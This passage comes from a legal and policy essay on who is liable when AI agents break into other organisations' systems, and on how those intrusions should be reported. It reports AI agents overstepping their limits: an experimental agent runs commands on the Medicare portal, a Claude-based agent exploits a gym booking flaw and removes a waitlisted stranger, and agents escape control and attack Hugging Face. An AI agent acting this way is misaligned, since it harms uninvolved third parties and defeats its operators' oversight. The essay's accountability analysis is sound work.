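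| Operator | The task and the choice of agent | Very little, until the agent does something odd | Clear limits and a look at the logs: cheap, but only partly effective |
| System owner | What is on the internet and who may use it | That strangers will probe any public site | Closing unneeded access and watching the logs: moderate |
| System vendor | The software and its default settings | The flaws typical of such software | Adding a missing check: usually cheap, and protects every customer |

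Suppose an AI company runs a million research tasks a month, and ten of them end in a break-in that costs the victim $50,000 to investigate and repair. The expected loss is $500,000 a month. Monitoring that stops nine of the ten would save $450,000, so under Hand's formula the company is careless if it could have bought the monitoring for less and didn't. If those ten break-ins fall at random among 100,000 public websites, each owner's expected loss is $5 a month, and no agency would pay $20,000 for a security review to save that.

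These invented figures illustrate why the operator of a large fleet of agents is usually better placed to act than the owner of any one website. The owner still has some responsibility, because criminals can use the same flaw. If the threat from criminals already justifies the review, keeping agents out as well adds no cost.

Each party's share of responsibility also changes with how much control it has. A firm that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and runs it on its own machines takes on most of the responsibility. A charity that types one sentence into a commercial product has much less control, and should bear little responsibility unless it ignored a warning.

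### The gym's waiting list

In the Australian gym case, unlike the Medicare case, the developer and the operator were different parties. *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* (Jungco, 2026) retells the story from ABC News. Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, was experimenting with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, using Anthropic's Claude as its model.

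The agent had already got round the gym's booking limit when Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list, asked whether it could move him to the top. It replied that it had tested a flaw in cancellations on the person in first place, so Andrew was now third. It later acknowledged that it should have done a dry run. Andrew then used the agent to report the flaw to the company that supplied the booking software.

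Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC News that the user, the developer of the agent software, the model developer or the operator of the vulnerable system might be liable, depending on the circumstances. This list is reasonable, but it does not rank the parties.

From the displaced customer's point of view, the booking software's vendor seems most at fault. Checking that a person owns the booking they are cancelling is a basic safeguard, and it would have protected every customer of every gym that used the software. Andrew is next. He only asked a question and didn't tell the agent to remove anyone, but he had just watched it exploit the same system and could have told it to ask before changing anything. Anthropic is also partly responsible, because its model responded to a question by taking an irreversible step against a stranger. OpenClaw's developers could have required approval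 for such steps, though users can often switch approvals off.

The gym's customer lost a place in a queue, so nobody is likely to sue. The case differs from the Medicare case mainly in who was harmed. The customer relied on the gym and its vendor to protect the booking and can blame them for failing, whereas the harm in the Medicare case fell mostly on the agency whose own site had the flaw.

### Negligence when the agent read only totals

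A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. Services Australia could make a decent case that OpenAI was careless, since the company ran a model on the live internet without its usual safeguards. Causation would not be difficult to show either, but the agency would struggle to establish duty and damage.

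The portal's owner lost staff and penetration testers' time, and the use of the portal, which was offline when Martin wrote about it in late September. Lawyers call financial loss without injury or property damage pure economic loss. Courts are wary of compensating it because one careless act can cost a vast number of people a little money each. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), the High Court of Australia allowed potato growers to recover lost export income after a company supplied diseased seed to a neighbouring farm. The company knew that nearby growers were at risk, and the growers could not protect themselves.

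Services Australia is in a weaker position than the growers. OpenAI had no particular agency in mind, although a question about medicine spending in Victoria was likely to send an agent to an Australian health website. Services Australia could also have protected itself by fixing the portal. A court might still find that OpenAI owed it a duty, but the agency could not rely on that.

The small test file probably does not turn the loss into property damage. In a similar case, *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a former employee who sent thousands of unwanted emails through Intel's system had not committed trespass to its computers, because the emails neither damaged them nor impaired their working. Australian courts need not follow that decision, but it shows how hard it is to win damages for access that leaves a computer running as before.

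Even if an agency's claim succeeds, it might not recover its full loss. For purely financial losses caused by carelessness, Australian states generally make each wrongdoer liable only for its own share of the loss. If a court assigned 20% to a bankrupt software contractor, the agency would have to bear that 20% itself.

### Privacy, contract and defective products

Australians have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy since June 2025. The claimant must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the invasion must have been intentional or reckless, not merely careless. Only individuals whose own affairs were exposed can sue, but they don't need to have suffered financial loss. On the known facts, the Medicare agent read no individual's records, so nobody seems to have a claim.

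However, totals can sometimes identify individuals. According to Services Australia's *Medicare Statistics* page, the portal would show an asterisk instead of figures for non-binary patients until their number reached a threshold. A table showing that one such patient in a small age group had a particular treatment could identify that person to anyone who knew them. No one has reported that the agent obtained suppressed figures, but an investigator should check whether it did before accepting that the aggregate data is harmless.

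If an AI agent did read patients' records, the patients might have a stronger complaint against the government agency than against the AI company. Australian privacy law requires agencies to take reasonable steps to protect personal information, and the privacy commissioner can award compensation when an agency fails to do so, even without proof that it was reckless.

A contract claim requires an agreement and a breach, but can succeed without proof of carelessness. Services Australia had no negotiated contract covering OpenAI's research agents, so it could rely at most on its website's terms. Contracts matter more between the parties behind the agent. A start-up's terms may cap what it owes the charity that uses its product, and the AI company's terms may do the same to the start-up. These caps can leave the party with the least bargaining power paying for the harm, even if it could do the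 least to prevent it. They do not normally bind an outsider whose system the agent entered.

Under product liability, a claimant does not have to prove fault, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Australia's consumer law treats software as a product but mainly compensates individuals for injury and damage to household property, so it would not help a government agency. It also applies to goods that a business has supplied, whereas the Medicare agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never released.

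The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. A court can order the company being sued to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

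Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a family could claim if an agent destroyed its photographs, but a government agency could not. An invasion of privacy does not by itself count as damage. The directive may matter more for system vendors. If a flaw in their product contributed to the damage, they cannot reduce what they owe the consumer by pointing out that somebody else exploited it. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, which could protect volunteers who build agent programs.

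American states are already testing similar claims. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's lawsuit of 1 June includes counts of negligence and strict liability. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. That case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, who are OpenAI's customers, but the owner of a website that an agent enters has usually never dealt with the company.

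### California's argument that the attack was foreseeable

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a 31-page filing in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers the public. He therefore does not have to prove the elements of negligence, but his argument uses the same ideas.

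The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were good at hacking and prone to destructive or deceptive shortcuts, but still removed safeguards for testing and used an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

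Bonta also complains that the models do not behave predictably. This is consistent with the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because under negligence law the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the victim and the method need not be. A person who lets an aggressive dog off its lead, for example, can foresee that it will bite somebody without knowing whom.

Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". If every laboratory knows about the problem, OpenAI can hardly call it unforeseeable. The company could still argue that it took as much care as its competitors, but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugs unseaworthy for lacking working radios, although few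 tug owners supplied them at the time.

Bonta's case is weaker for the Medicare access than for Hugging Face, because nobody had asked the Medicare agent to practise hacking. If the signs of escaped agents that OpenAI missed appeared before 19 June, the company should have cut off live internet access for its other experimental models too. If they appeared later, a claimant would have to rely on the company's general knowledge of what such models can do.

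The complaint also mentions attacks on foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". If this means the Medicare portal, the wording overstates the evidence, since OpenAI and the Australian government both say the agent reached no personal records. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of withholding details of the full set of incidents, which would help show what it knew and when.

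*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants restitution for people who lost money and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe only $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer misled by OpenAI's safety promises. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender the profits they earned, which would matter much more to the company than a $200,000 penalty. The case is less than three weeks old, and no court has tested the allegations.

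Four advocacy groups filed a separate complaint the same month, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of endangering the public, and cite the Australian access as an example. The groups go further than Bonta because they argue that there is no reliable way to control these systems. If so, better monitoring would not be enough, and the only reasonable precaution might be to stop running them. Bonta's argument is easier to prove because he points to specific safeguards that OpenAI could have used.

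### Laws aimed at autonomous systems

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by asserting that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore cannot argue in such a claim that an agent's independent decision broke the link between the company's conduct and the harm.

Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was more at fault, so the law does not make anyone automatically liable. If the gym case had happened in California, Andrew, OpenClaw's developers and Anthropic could not have used the defence that the agent acted by itself, but each could have blamed the others or the booking software. The law refers to harm to "the plaintiff", so it fits a private claim, such as one by Hugging Face, more naturally than Bonta's action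 on behalf of the public. The law would not bind an Australian court applying Australian law.

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would put more of the burden on developers. It would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. In early December the Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

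Making the developer liable would spare the victim from having to work out whether the model, the harness or the instructions caused the intrusion, and the developer could recover some of the money from its business customers by contract. Developers are also the only party that can change a model's behaviour for every user. But the rule would be unfair where a customer had deliberately removed the safeguards, and it could leave agent providers with too little reason to build in approval steps. A better rule would make the developer pay the victim first, then let it recover the money from whoever disabled a precaution.

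### Who supplied the Medicare portal's software

The portal's reporting software almost certainly came from SAS, an American company that sells data analysis software. The web address of Services Australia's reports page contains "SAS.Web". The archived code that Martin examined sent visitors to a component called "SASStoredProcess", and "stored process" is SAS's term for a prepared program that runs when somebody requests a report.

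These names identify the maker of the reporting engine, but not who built the forms, wrote the individual report programs or chose the settings. The agency's own staff, SAS or a contractor could have done that work. No one has published which part contained the flaw that let the agent run commands.

Liability depends partly on where the flaw was. If it was in SAS's standard product, other customers may have had it too, and SAS was best placed to fix it for all of them. If it was in a report program written for Medicare, whoever wrote and tested that program is responsible. Guest access looks more like a decision about this particular site, since it arrived with the March 2025 upgrade. There is no good basis yet for assigning SAS a share of the responsibility.

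### The unlocked door

Services Australia put the software on the internet and was responsible for keeping it safe, whoever wrote it. In its 2024 audit, ANAO found that the agency had no documented approach to assessing threats and vulnerabilities. Such assessments might have exposed the portal's flaw. The agency's registers of critical systems and data were incomplete. It had a system for monitoring security alerts but no process for retrieving and analysing archived records, and it would have needed such records in September to reconstruct what an agent did in June.

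The audit covered how the agency handled and recovered from incidents. It did not test the Medicare portal, and the auditors left out technical details that might have helped attackers. The agency then had two years to act on the findings, so they are evidence of weak practices in 2024 but do not prove carelessness in 2026. Old technology does not fully explain the access either, because the portal had been upgraded only fifteen months earlier.

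Poor security at the agency would not make the access authorised, but it could reduce the damages. Australian courts generally do not let an intentional wrongdoer reduce damages by pointing to the victim's carelessness, but a merely careless defendant can do so. The fact that nobody at OpenAI intended the access would therefore help the company to shift part of the loss to Services Australia. The barge owner in *Carroll Towing* likewise recovered less because it had left nobody aboard.

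An agency that holds other people's information is also more like a bank than a householder, who owes strangers no duty to lock the door. An agency's carelessness matters most to the people whose data it holds. If criminals had used the same flaw to steal patients' records, the patients could fairly have blamed the agency as well as the thieves.

Bonta argues in the California Attorney General's complaint that governments and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. He is right about extra costs, such as handling thousands of agents probing a site at once. But basic access control is not an extra cost, because every public website needs it to keep out ordinary criminals.

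OpenAI should bear most of the responsibility for the Medicare access. It controlled the model, the task and the internet connection, and it could have used stored web pages from the start. Services Australia should bear a smaller share for leaving a serious flaw on a public server and failing to notice its use. The balance changes when the operator controls less or the owner's system releases the data.

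| Scenario | Who bears the main share | Why | Who else contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company's experimental agent runs commands on a government server while looking for a statistic, as in the Medicare case | The AI company, as developer and operator | It ran the model on the live internet without the usual safeguards or adequate monitoring | The agency, and perhaps its vendor, for the flaw |
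| A charity asks a commercial research agent for a list of grants, and the agent gets round a refusal on the agency's website | The agent provider | It chose the tools and let the agent continue without approval | The model developer, if the model often does this; the agency and its contractor, for the missing check |
| A customer's agent cancels a stranger's gym booking | The vendor of the booking software | An elementary check would have protected every customer | The customer, who had already seen the agent exploit the system; the model developer |
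| An agent uses the credentials that a public crime map gives every visitor, and receives internal logs | The system owner | It gave out the credentials, and its system returned the logs without any barrier | The operator, if it keeps or uses the logs after noticing what they are |

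## Who must be told, how soon and with what information

A system owner cannot repair anything or claim damages until it learns that an agent got in. Most breach notification laws put the duty to report on the organisation that suffered the breach, on the assumption that it will be the first to know. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the access by 12 August, but Services Australia did not know about it until its staff opened OpenAI's email on 11 September. A law that bound only the victim would have had no effect during that month, because Services Australia did not know there was a breach to report.

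### Duties on the victim

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers assets such as power grids, ports and hospitals with intensive care units. Whoever is responsible for an asset must report cyber incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate. They must do so within 12 hours of becoming aware of an incident that has a significant impact on an essential service, or within 72 hours for a lesser incident, such as one that affects the confidentiality of the asset's data. These rules apply whatever the cause, so they would cover an AI agent's unauthorised access to a hospital's network. But the Act generally excludes assets owned by the federal government.

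Under the government's security manual, federal agencies should instead report cyber security incidents to ASD as soon as possible after discovering them. Services Australia took four days to report the incident after reading the email.

The notifiable data breaches scheme in the Privacy Act does bind federal agencies. It applies when someone gets unauthorised access to personal information and this is likely to cause a person serious harm. The agency must then tell the privacy commissioner and the people affected as soon as practicable. An agency that only suspects such a breach must make what Sparke Helmore call a "reasonable and expeditious assessment", normally within 30 days. If the Medicare agent had opened a list of patients and their treatments, Services Australia would probably have had to notify those patients. OpenAI would still have had no duty under the scheme, which binds the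 organisation that held the information.

Sparke Helmore also advise organisations to notify an AI provider immediately and ask for details if they suspect it of compromising their systems. This is good advice for a victim that has noticed something, as Hugging Face had, but Services Australia had not noticed anything.

The remaining Australian duty concerns ransom. Since 30 May 2025, businesses with a turnover of at least A$3 million have had to report any ransomware or extortion payment within 72 hours, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026). The rule is irrelevant to these cases because a research agent demands no money, but it shows that Parliament will impose a short deadline when it can define the event precisely.

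The United States took a similar approach in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The Act gives critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident to the federal cyber security agency, CISA, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Companies don't have to comply until a final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for that rule and then set a target of May 2026.

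Victims that do have a duty to report are often slow to do so. Australian government bodies take about as long to report a breach as OpenAI took to report the Medicare access, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026). Extending the victim's duties would therefore be a poor remedy even if victims noticed agents more often.

### Duties on AI developers

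The European Union's AI Act has two reporting rules. The first, Article 73, applies to companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or medical diagnosis. These companies must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner if someone has died or the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. An incident is serious only if it leads to one of a few harms, such as serious damage to health or property or an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed earlier that year to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

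Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyber security breach involving their model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the agents' takeover of a dormant German wiki does not fit cleanly into either the security or the harm category.

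The Medicare access looks much more like a security breach than the wiki posts do. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the model that entered the portal, so it could argue that the duty did not apply.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has no such gap for unreleased models. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. But the law covers only four kinds of incident, and an agent that runs commands on a statistics server fits none of them. Two require a death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from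 a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its list of incidents now largely follows California's, but the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. That version included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The quoted words describe the Medicare agent well, but the risk condition might still have excluded it, because critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

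### The Medicare dates under each law

The last column of this table gives the date notice would have been due if the law had been in force and had covered the access. Deadlines for developers run from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have learned of the incident. Deadlines for victims run from when Services Australia's staff read the email.

| Law | Who reports to whom | In force in December 2026? | Did it cover the Medicare access? | Notice due if it had |
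|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's critical infrastructure law | Victim to ASD | Yes | Almost certainly not | 14 September |
| Australia's notifiable data breaches scheme | Victim to the privacy commissioner and affected people | Yes | No, on the known facts | Assessment by about 11 October, then as soon as practicable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to a national authority | No, postponed | No | 27 August |
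| EU AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models | Developer to the AI Office | Yes | Probably not | 17 August |
| California's SB 53 | Developer to the state emergency office | Yes | No | 27 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to the state | No, starts in January 2027 | No | 15 August |
| CIRCIA | Victim to CISA | Only once a final rule takes effect | No | 14 September |

None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia about the incident. The laws that apply to victims cover fairly minor incidents, but Services Australia could not report one it did not know about. OpenAI did know, but the laws that apply to developers require reports only for harm far more serious than occurred here, and those reports go to officials in Brussels, Sacramento or Albany. Lowering the threshold in SB 53 would solve only part of the problem, because the Californian emergency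 office that receives the reports has no duty to pass them on to the Australian government.

European privacy law has a closer precedent. A company that processes personal data for another must tell it about a breach "without undue delay", so the duty falls on the company that discovers the breach. Those two companies have a contract, however. An AI developer usually has no contract with the owner of a website that its agent enters, so a duty to notify the owner would have to come from statute.

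A reporting deadline would also have removed only part of the delay. Of the nearly 83 days between the access and the email, about 54 passed before OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. No reporting deadline would have shortened those 54 days, because it would not yet have begun to run. A 72-hour rule would have brought the notice forward by 26 days. To detect the incident earlier, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents as they worked or review their records much sooner.

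### A report sent to the wrong kind of inbox

OpenAI used a channel meant for vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately and gives the owner time to repair it before telling the public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days. That period starts only after the finder warns the owner, so it does not justify taking four weeks to send the first message.

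On its web page *Report a cyber security system risk*, which gives the inbox's address, Services Australia promises to acknowledge reports within five business days and, if it confirms the risk, to reply within 21 business days. Its staff were quick by these standards, confirming the flaw on the third business day after the email arrived. The reply was not due until about 9 October.

The page also tells people not to use the inbox to report cyber-attacks, and directs them to a cybercrime form on ASD's website. That form is mainly for victims, so a company had no obvious place to report an intrusion by its own agent. This is a modest point in OpenAI's favour, though the company could still have telephoned ASD.

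Services Australia asks people who report a flaw through the inbox not to share the details with anyone else without its written permission. This makes sense for an unrepaired flaw, which criminals might use, but it could do real harm after an intrusion. A company that obeyed the condition could not give the details to ASD or to another agency that used the same software. The condition also conflicts with Kwon's later advice, reported by Information Age, to inform several parts of government.

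An intrusion is also more urgent than most flaws. A minor flaw can wait over a weekend, but after an intrusion staff need to save the server's logs before the system overwrites them, even if no tester has reproduced the flaw yet.

### What Australia plans to require

PM&C's third recommendation in the Rapid Review, on mandatory, time-bound reporting, sets no deadline and leaves open who would have to report. The fourth is to explore ways of supporting timely reports of incidents and near misses. Its example, quoted in Bot Mutiny, is to protect disclosures by AI developers and others in a way "analogous to existing Limited Use protections".

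The government was considering reporting duties before the public heard of the Medicare breach. In July, the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* described a change from voluntary to mandatory AI standards, with legislation expected early in 2027. On 18 September, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) described a plan to include such reporting in the new national rules. Albanese announced the breach six days later, which has probably made the planned law more urgent.

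On 10 November, the government said its bill would impose duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists incident reports to government among those duties. The planned regulator could impose "significant penalties" on a company that does not notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age. The value of the duty largely depends on how many hours or days "rapidly" means, which nobody has yet specified. Under that wording, OpenAI's lawyers might have thought in August that four weeks was rapid enough for a complicated investigation.

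The announced plan would also miss a small firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. The duty should cover whoever holds the agent's records, though a small firm could reasonably fill in a simpler form.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Neither has much reason to object, because a company that discloses an intrusion under a voluntary system looks worse than a competitor that keeps quiet, and mandatory reporting removes that disadvantage. Their support will mean more when a draft includes a deadline and penalties, because those cost money.

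### Partial facts now or a full account later

OpenAI had some reason to finish investigating before it told the agencies. An early warning can be wrong, and an agency might close a useful service for a week because of an error in another organisation's logs. Agencies may also start to ignore a company's warnings after several false alarms.

However, Services Australia's testers confirmed on 15 September that the flaw in the Medicare portal was still open, so anyone else who found it could have used it for at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the incident. OpenAI could have warned the agency about the flaw without knowing everything its agent had done. After the extra four weeks, it was still unclear whether the agent had obtained credentials.

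The European Union's NIS2 Directive avoids the choice by requiring several reports. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. In the early warning, the organisation has to indicate whether it suspects a malicious cause, but doesn't have to prove it. NIS2 again places the duty on the victim, but the same timetable would suit an AI company at least as well, since it already holds the agent's records.

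When an agent has got into a live system, 24 hours is a reasonable limit for giving notice if the agent is still active or anyone could exploit the flaw. The Medicare access would have met the second condition, so notice would have been due on 13 August. In other cases 72 hours should be enough. The final report could take a month, or longer if the regulator agrees.

Lawmakers also have to decide when the reporting period starts, which is harder than choosing its length. If it started whenever monitoring software flagged a run, the company would have to report many false alarms. If it started only after a full investigation, the company could delay its report by investigating slowly. A workable rule would start the period when a staff member has reasonable grounds to believe that an agent gained access without permission, and would separately require staff to review serious flags within a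 fixed time, perhaps a week. Without the second requirement, a company could avoid reporting by leaving flags unread.

### Minor probes

OpenAI's own threshold did not require disclosure in the Institute of Health and Welfare's case, but the institute would surely have wanted to know about the failed attempts on its access controls. Companies that set their own threshold tend to base it on what they did wrong, whereas the owner of a system wants to know whether its defences held.

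Reporting every failed request would be useless, because very few of the failed requests that agents sent to the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada contained attack code. It makes more sense to report each campaign once, and only if the agents used an attack technique.

The company would then have to send the owner a separate notice of each completed entry within the time limit, even if the agent took nothing of value. If an agent used an attack technique on a live system and failed, the company would include the attempt in a monthly summary to a central body, with the target's name, the kind of technique and the agent's task. If the attempt had uncovered a weakness, the company would tell the owner at once. The company would not have to report an agent that asks for a page, is refused and looks elsewhere.

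Under this scheme, the Medicare portal and the Victorian health agency would each have received an individual notice, and the attempts on the Institute of Health and Welfare would have gone into the August or September summary. The NSW crime map is a borderline case because its system provided internal logs without any barrier. A developer that is unsure whether an owner meant to allow something should ask, because asking takes little effort and only the owner can answer.

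The monthly summaries would also help reveal patterns across companies. An AI company can see all of its own agents' attempts but none of its competitors', and each website owner sees only its own visitors. A body that received summaries from several companies could notice that agents from different developers were trying the same method, or that attempts had risen after a particular model came into use.

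### One contact point or many

OpenAI told the five Australian bodies separately over three weeks, and each then had to decide whom else to tell. A single national contact point would have shown on the first day that more than one government was involved, because OpenAI wrote to Services Australia and the Victorian health department on the same day.

ASD is the natural choice to receive the first report, because it already takes incident reports from agencies and infrastructure companies and runs a 24-hour hotline. It could pass reports to the AI Safety Institute, which knows more about models, and to the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The planned AI regulator would be a worse first contact, because a company's staff may hesitate to call a body that can fine them. The regulator could get its copy a few days later.

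But a central office can become a bottleneck, and it cannot repair anybody's website, so the company should contact the owner at the same time. If the owner doesn't acknowledge the message by the next day, ASD can find someone who will. It is much better placed to do this than a security team in San Francisco. Under this arrangement, an email that sat unread for a day and a half would have mattered less.

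AI companies also deal with many countries and cannot know which office to contact in each government. Most countries have a national computer emergency response team, and these teams already exchange warnings. It would be simplest for an AI company to tell the team in its own country and the team in the victim's country. The teams would still need an agreed list of facts to exchange, which the OECD's common reporting framework only partly provides.

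### Protecting those who report

The Limited Use protections that PM&C wants to imitate date from 2024. When a company volunteers information about an incident to ASD or the National Cyber Security Coordinator, officials can use it to help with the response, but generally cannot use it to pursue the company for breaking civil law. Regulators can still use their own powers to obtain the same facts. Parliament designed the protections for victims, who might otherwise stay silent for fear that the privacy commissioner would punish them for poor security. The protections do not obviously cover a company whose agent broke into somebody else's system, which is why PM&C called for something "analogous".

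Protecting a victim is easier to justify than protecting the organisation responsible. Services Australia might have left a weakness in its system, but OpenAI's agent used it to get in. If a company could gain immunity by emailing a notification, it would have less reason to prevent the next intrusion.

American aviation offers a useful compromise. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential scheme to which pilots can report their own mistakes. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty for it, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA removes identifying details and publishes what other pilots can learn from.

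For AI agents, this would mean strong protection for near misses but weak protection for completed intrusions. A company that reported a failed probe on time would face no penalty for the probe. If the agent got in, the law would protect only the report, and investigators could still demand the agent's logs. The law would also have to require companies to keep those logs, since otherwise the only complete record might be the protected report. In either case, a company that missed the deadline would lose the protection, as OpenAI would have in the Medicare case.

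Aviation is an imperfect comparison, because protection may do less to change the behaviour of a large AI company than that of a pilot. An individual pilot can lose their licence, while a large company can treat a modest fine as a running cost. The pilots' scheme is also voluntary. Where reporting is compulsory, the penalty for not reporting already gives companies a reason to report, so Parliament can offer less protection in return. The case for generous protection is strongest for near misses, because outsiders will rarely discover them and a penalty for hiding them would be hard to enforce.

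### The contents of a first notice

OpenAI's 10 September email, much of which Information Age reproduces, gave staff no list of urgent steps. The company had used AI to help write it, according to a Guardian Australia report that Bot Mutiny cites. The use of AI would not matter if somebody had first decided what staff needed to do.

A first notice should tell the owner that an intrusion took place, when, and on which system. The owner also needs to know whether the agent is still active, what it read, changed or copied, and whether other people could get in the same way. The notice should include the task the agent was given, because it suggests what the agent was looking for. The company should identify anything it has not yet checked. The phrase "no evidence" is risky because a reader cannot tell whether the company searched and found nothing or has barely started.

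If OpenAI knew on 13 August most of what it wrote four weeks later, it could have sent ASD and Services Australia something like this:

> An AI agent run by OpenAI broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service on 19 June, and we need you to act today. The agent ran commands on your server between about 4 and 5 am Canberra time. We had asked it to find a published figure on spending on skin medicines, and nobody told it to enter your server. It is no longer running. It needed no password, so other people may be able to do the same. It read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. We have not found patient records in what it read, but we are still checking. We have not yet checked for passwords or keys, so we ask you to treat any stored on the server as exposed and replace them. We also ask you to restrict access to the reporting form and keep all server logs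 since June. We hold copies of what the agent retrieved and will not delete them until you have decided what you need. Our duty officer can explain the method by telephone at any hour. We will write again within 72 hours to tell you whether our agents reached other Australian systems.

The message deliberately leaves out the technical method because the flaw is still open and many people may read a shared inbox. Someone at the agency needs the method quickly, and the company can give the details by telephone or through an encrypted channel once it knows who is receiving them.

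The owner also needs to decide what the AI company should do with the copies its agent took. Deleting them, which may be the company's first instinct, would destroy the best evidence of what was exposed. If they include personal or classified information, the owner may want the company to store them securely and stop its own engineers from reading them. Services Australia would also have needed the original files to determine whether any contained credentials.

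The 72-hour update should start by listing any corrections to the first notice. By then the company should be able to supply the model's name and version, the agent's full instructions and a timestamped log of its requests, so that the agency can check the company's account against its own records.
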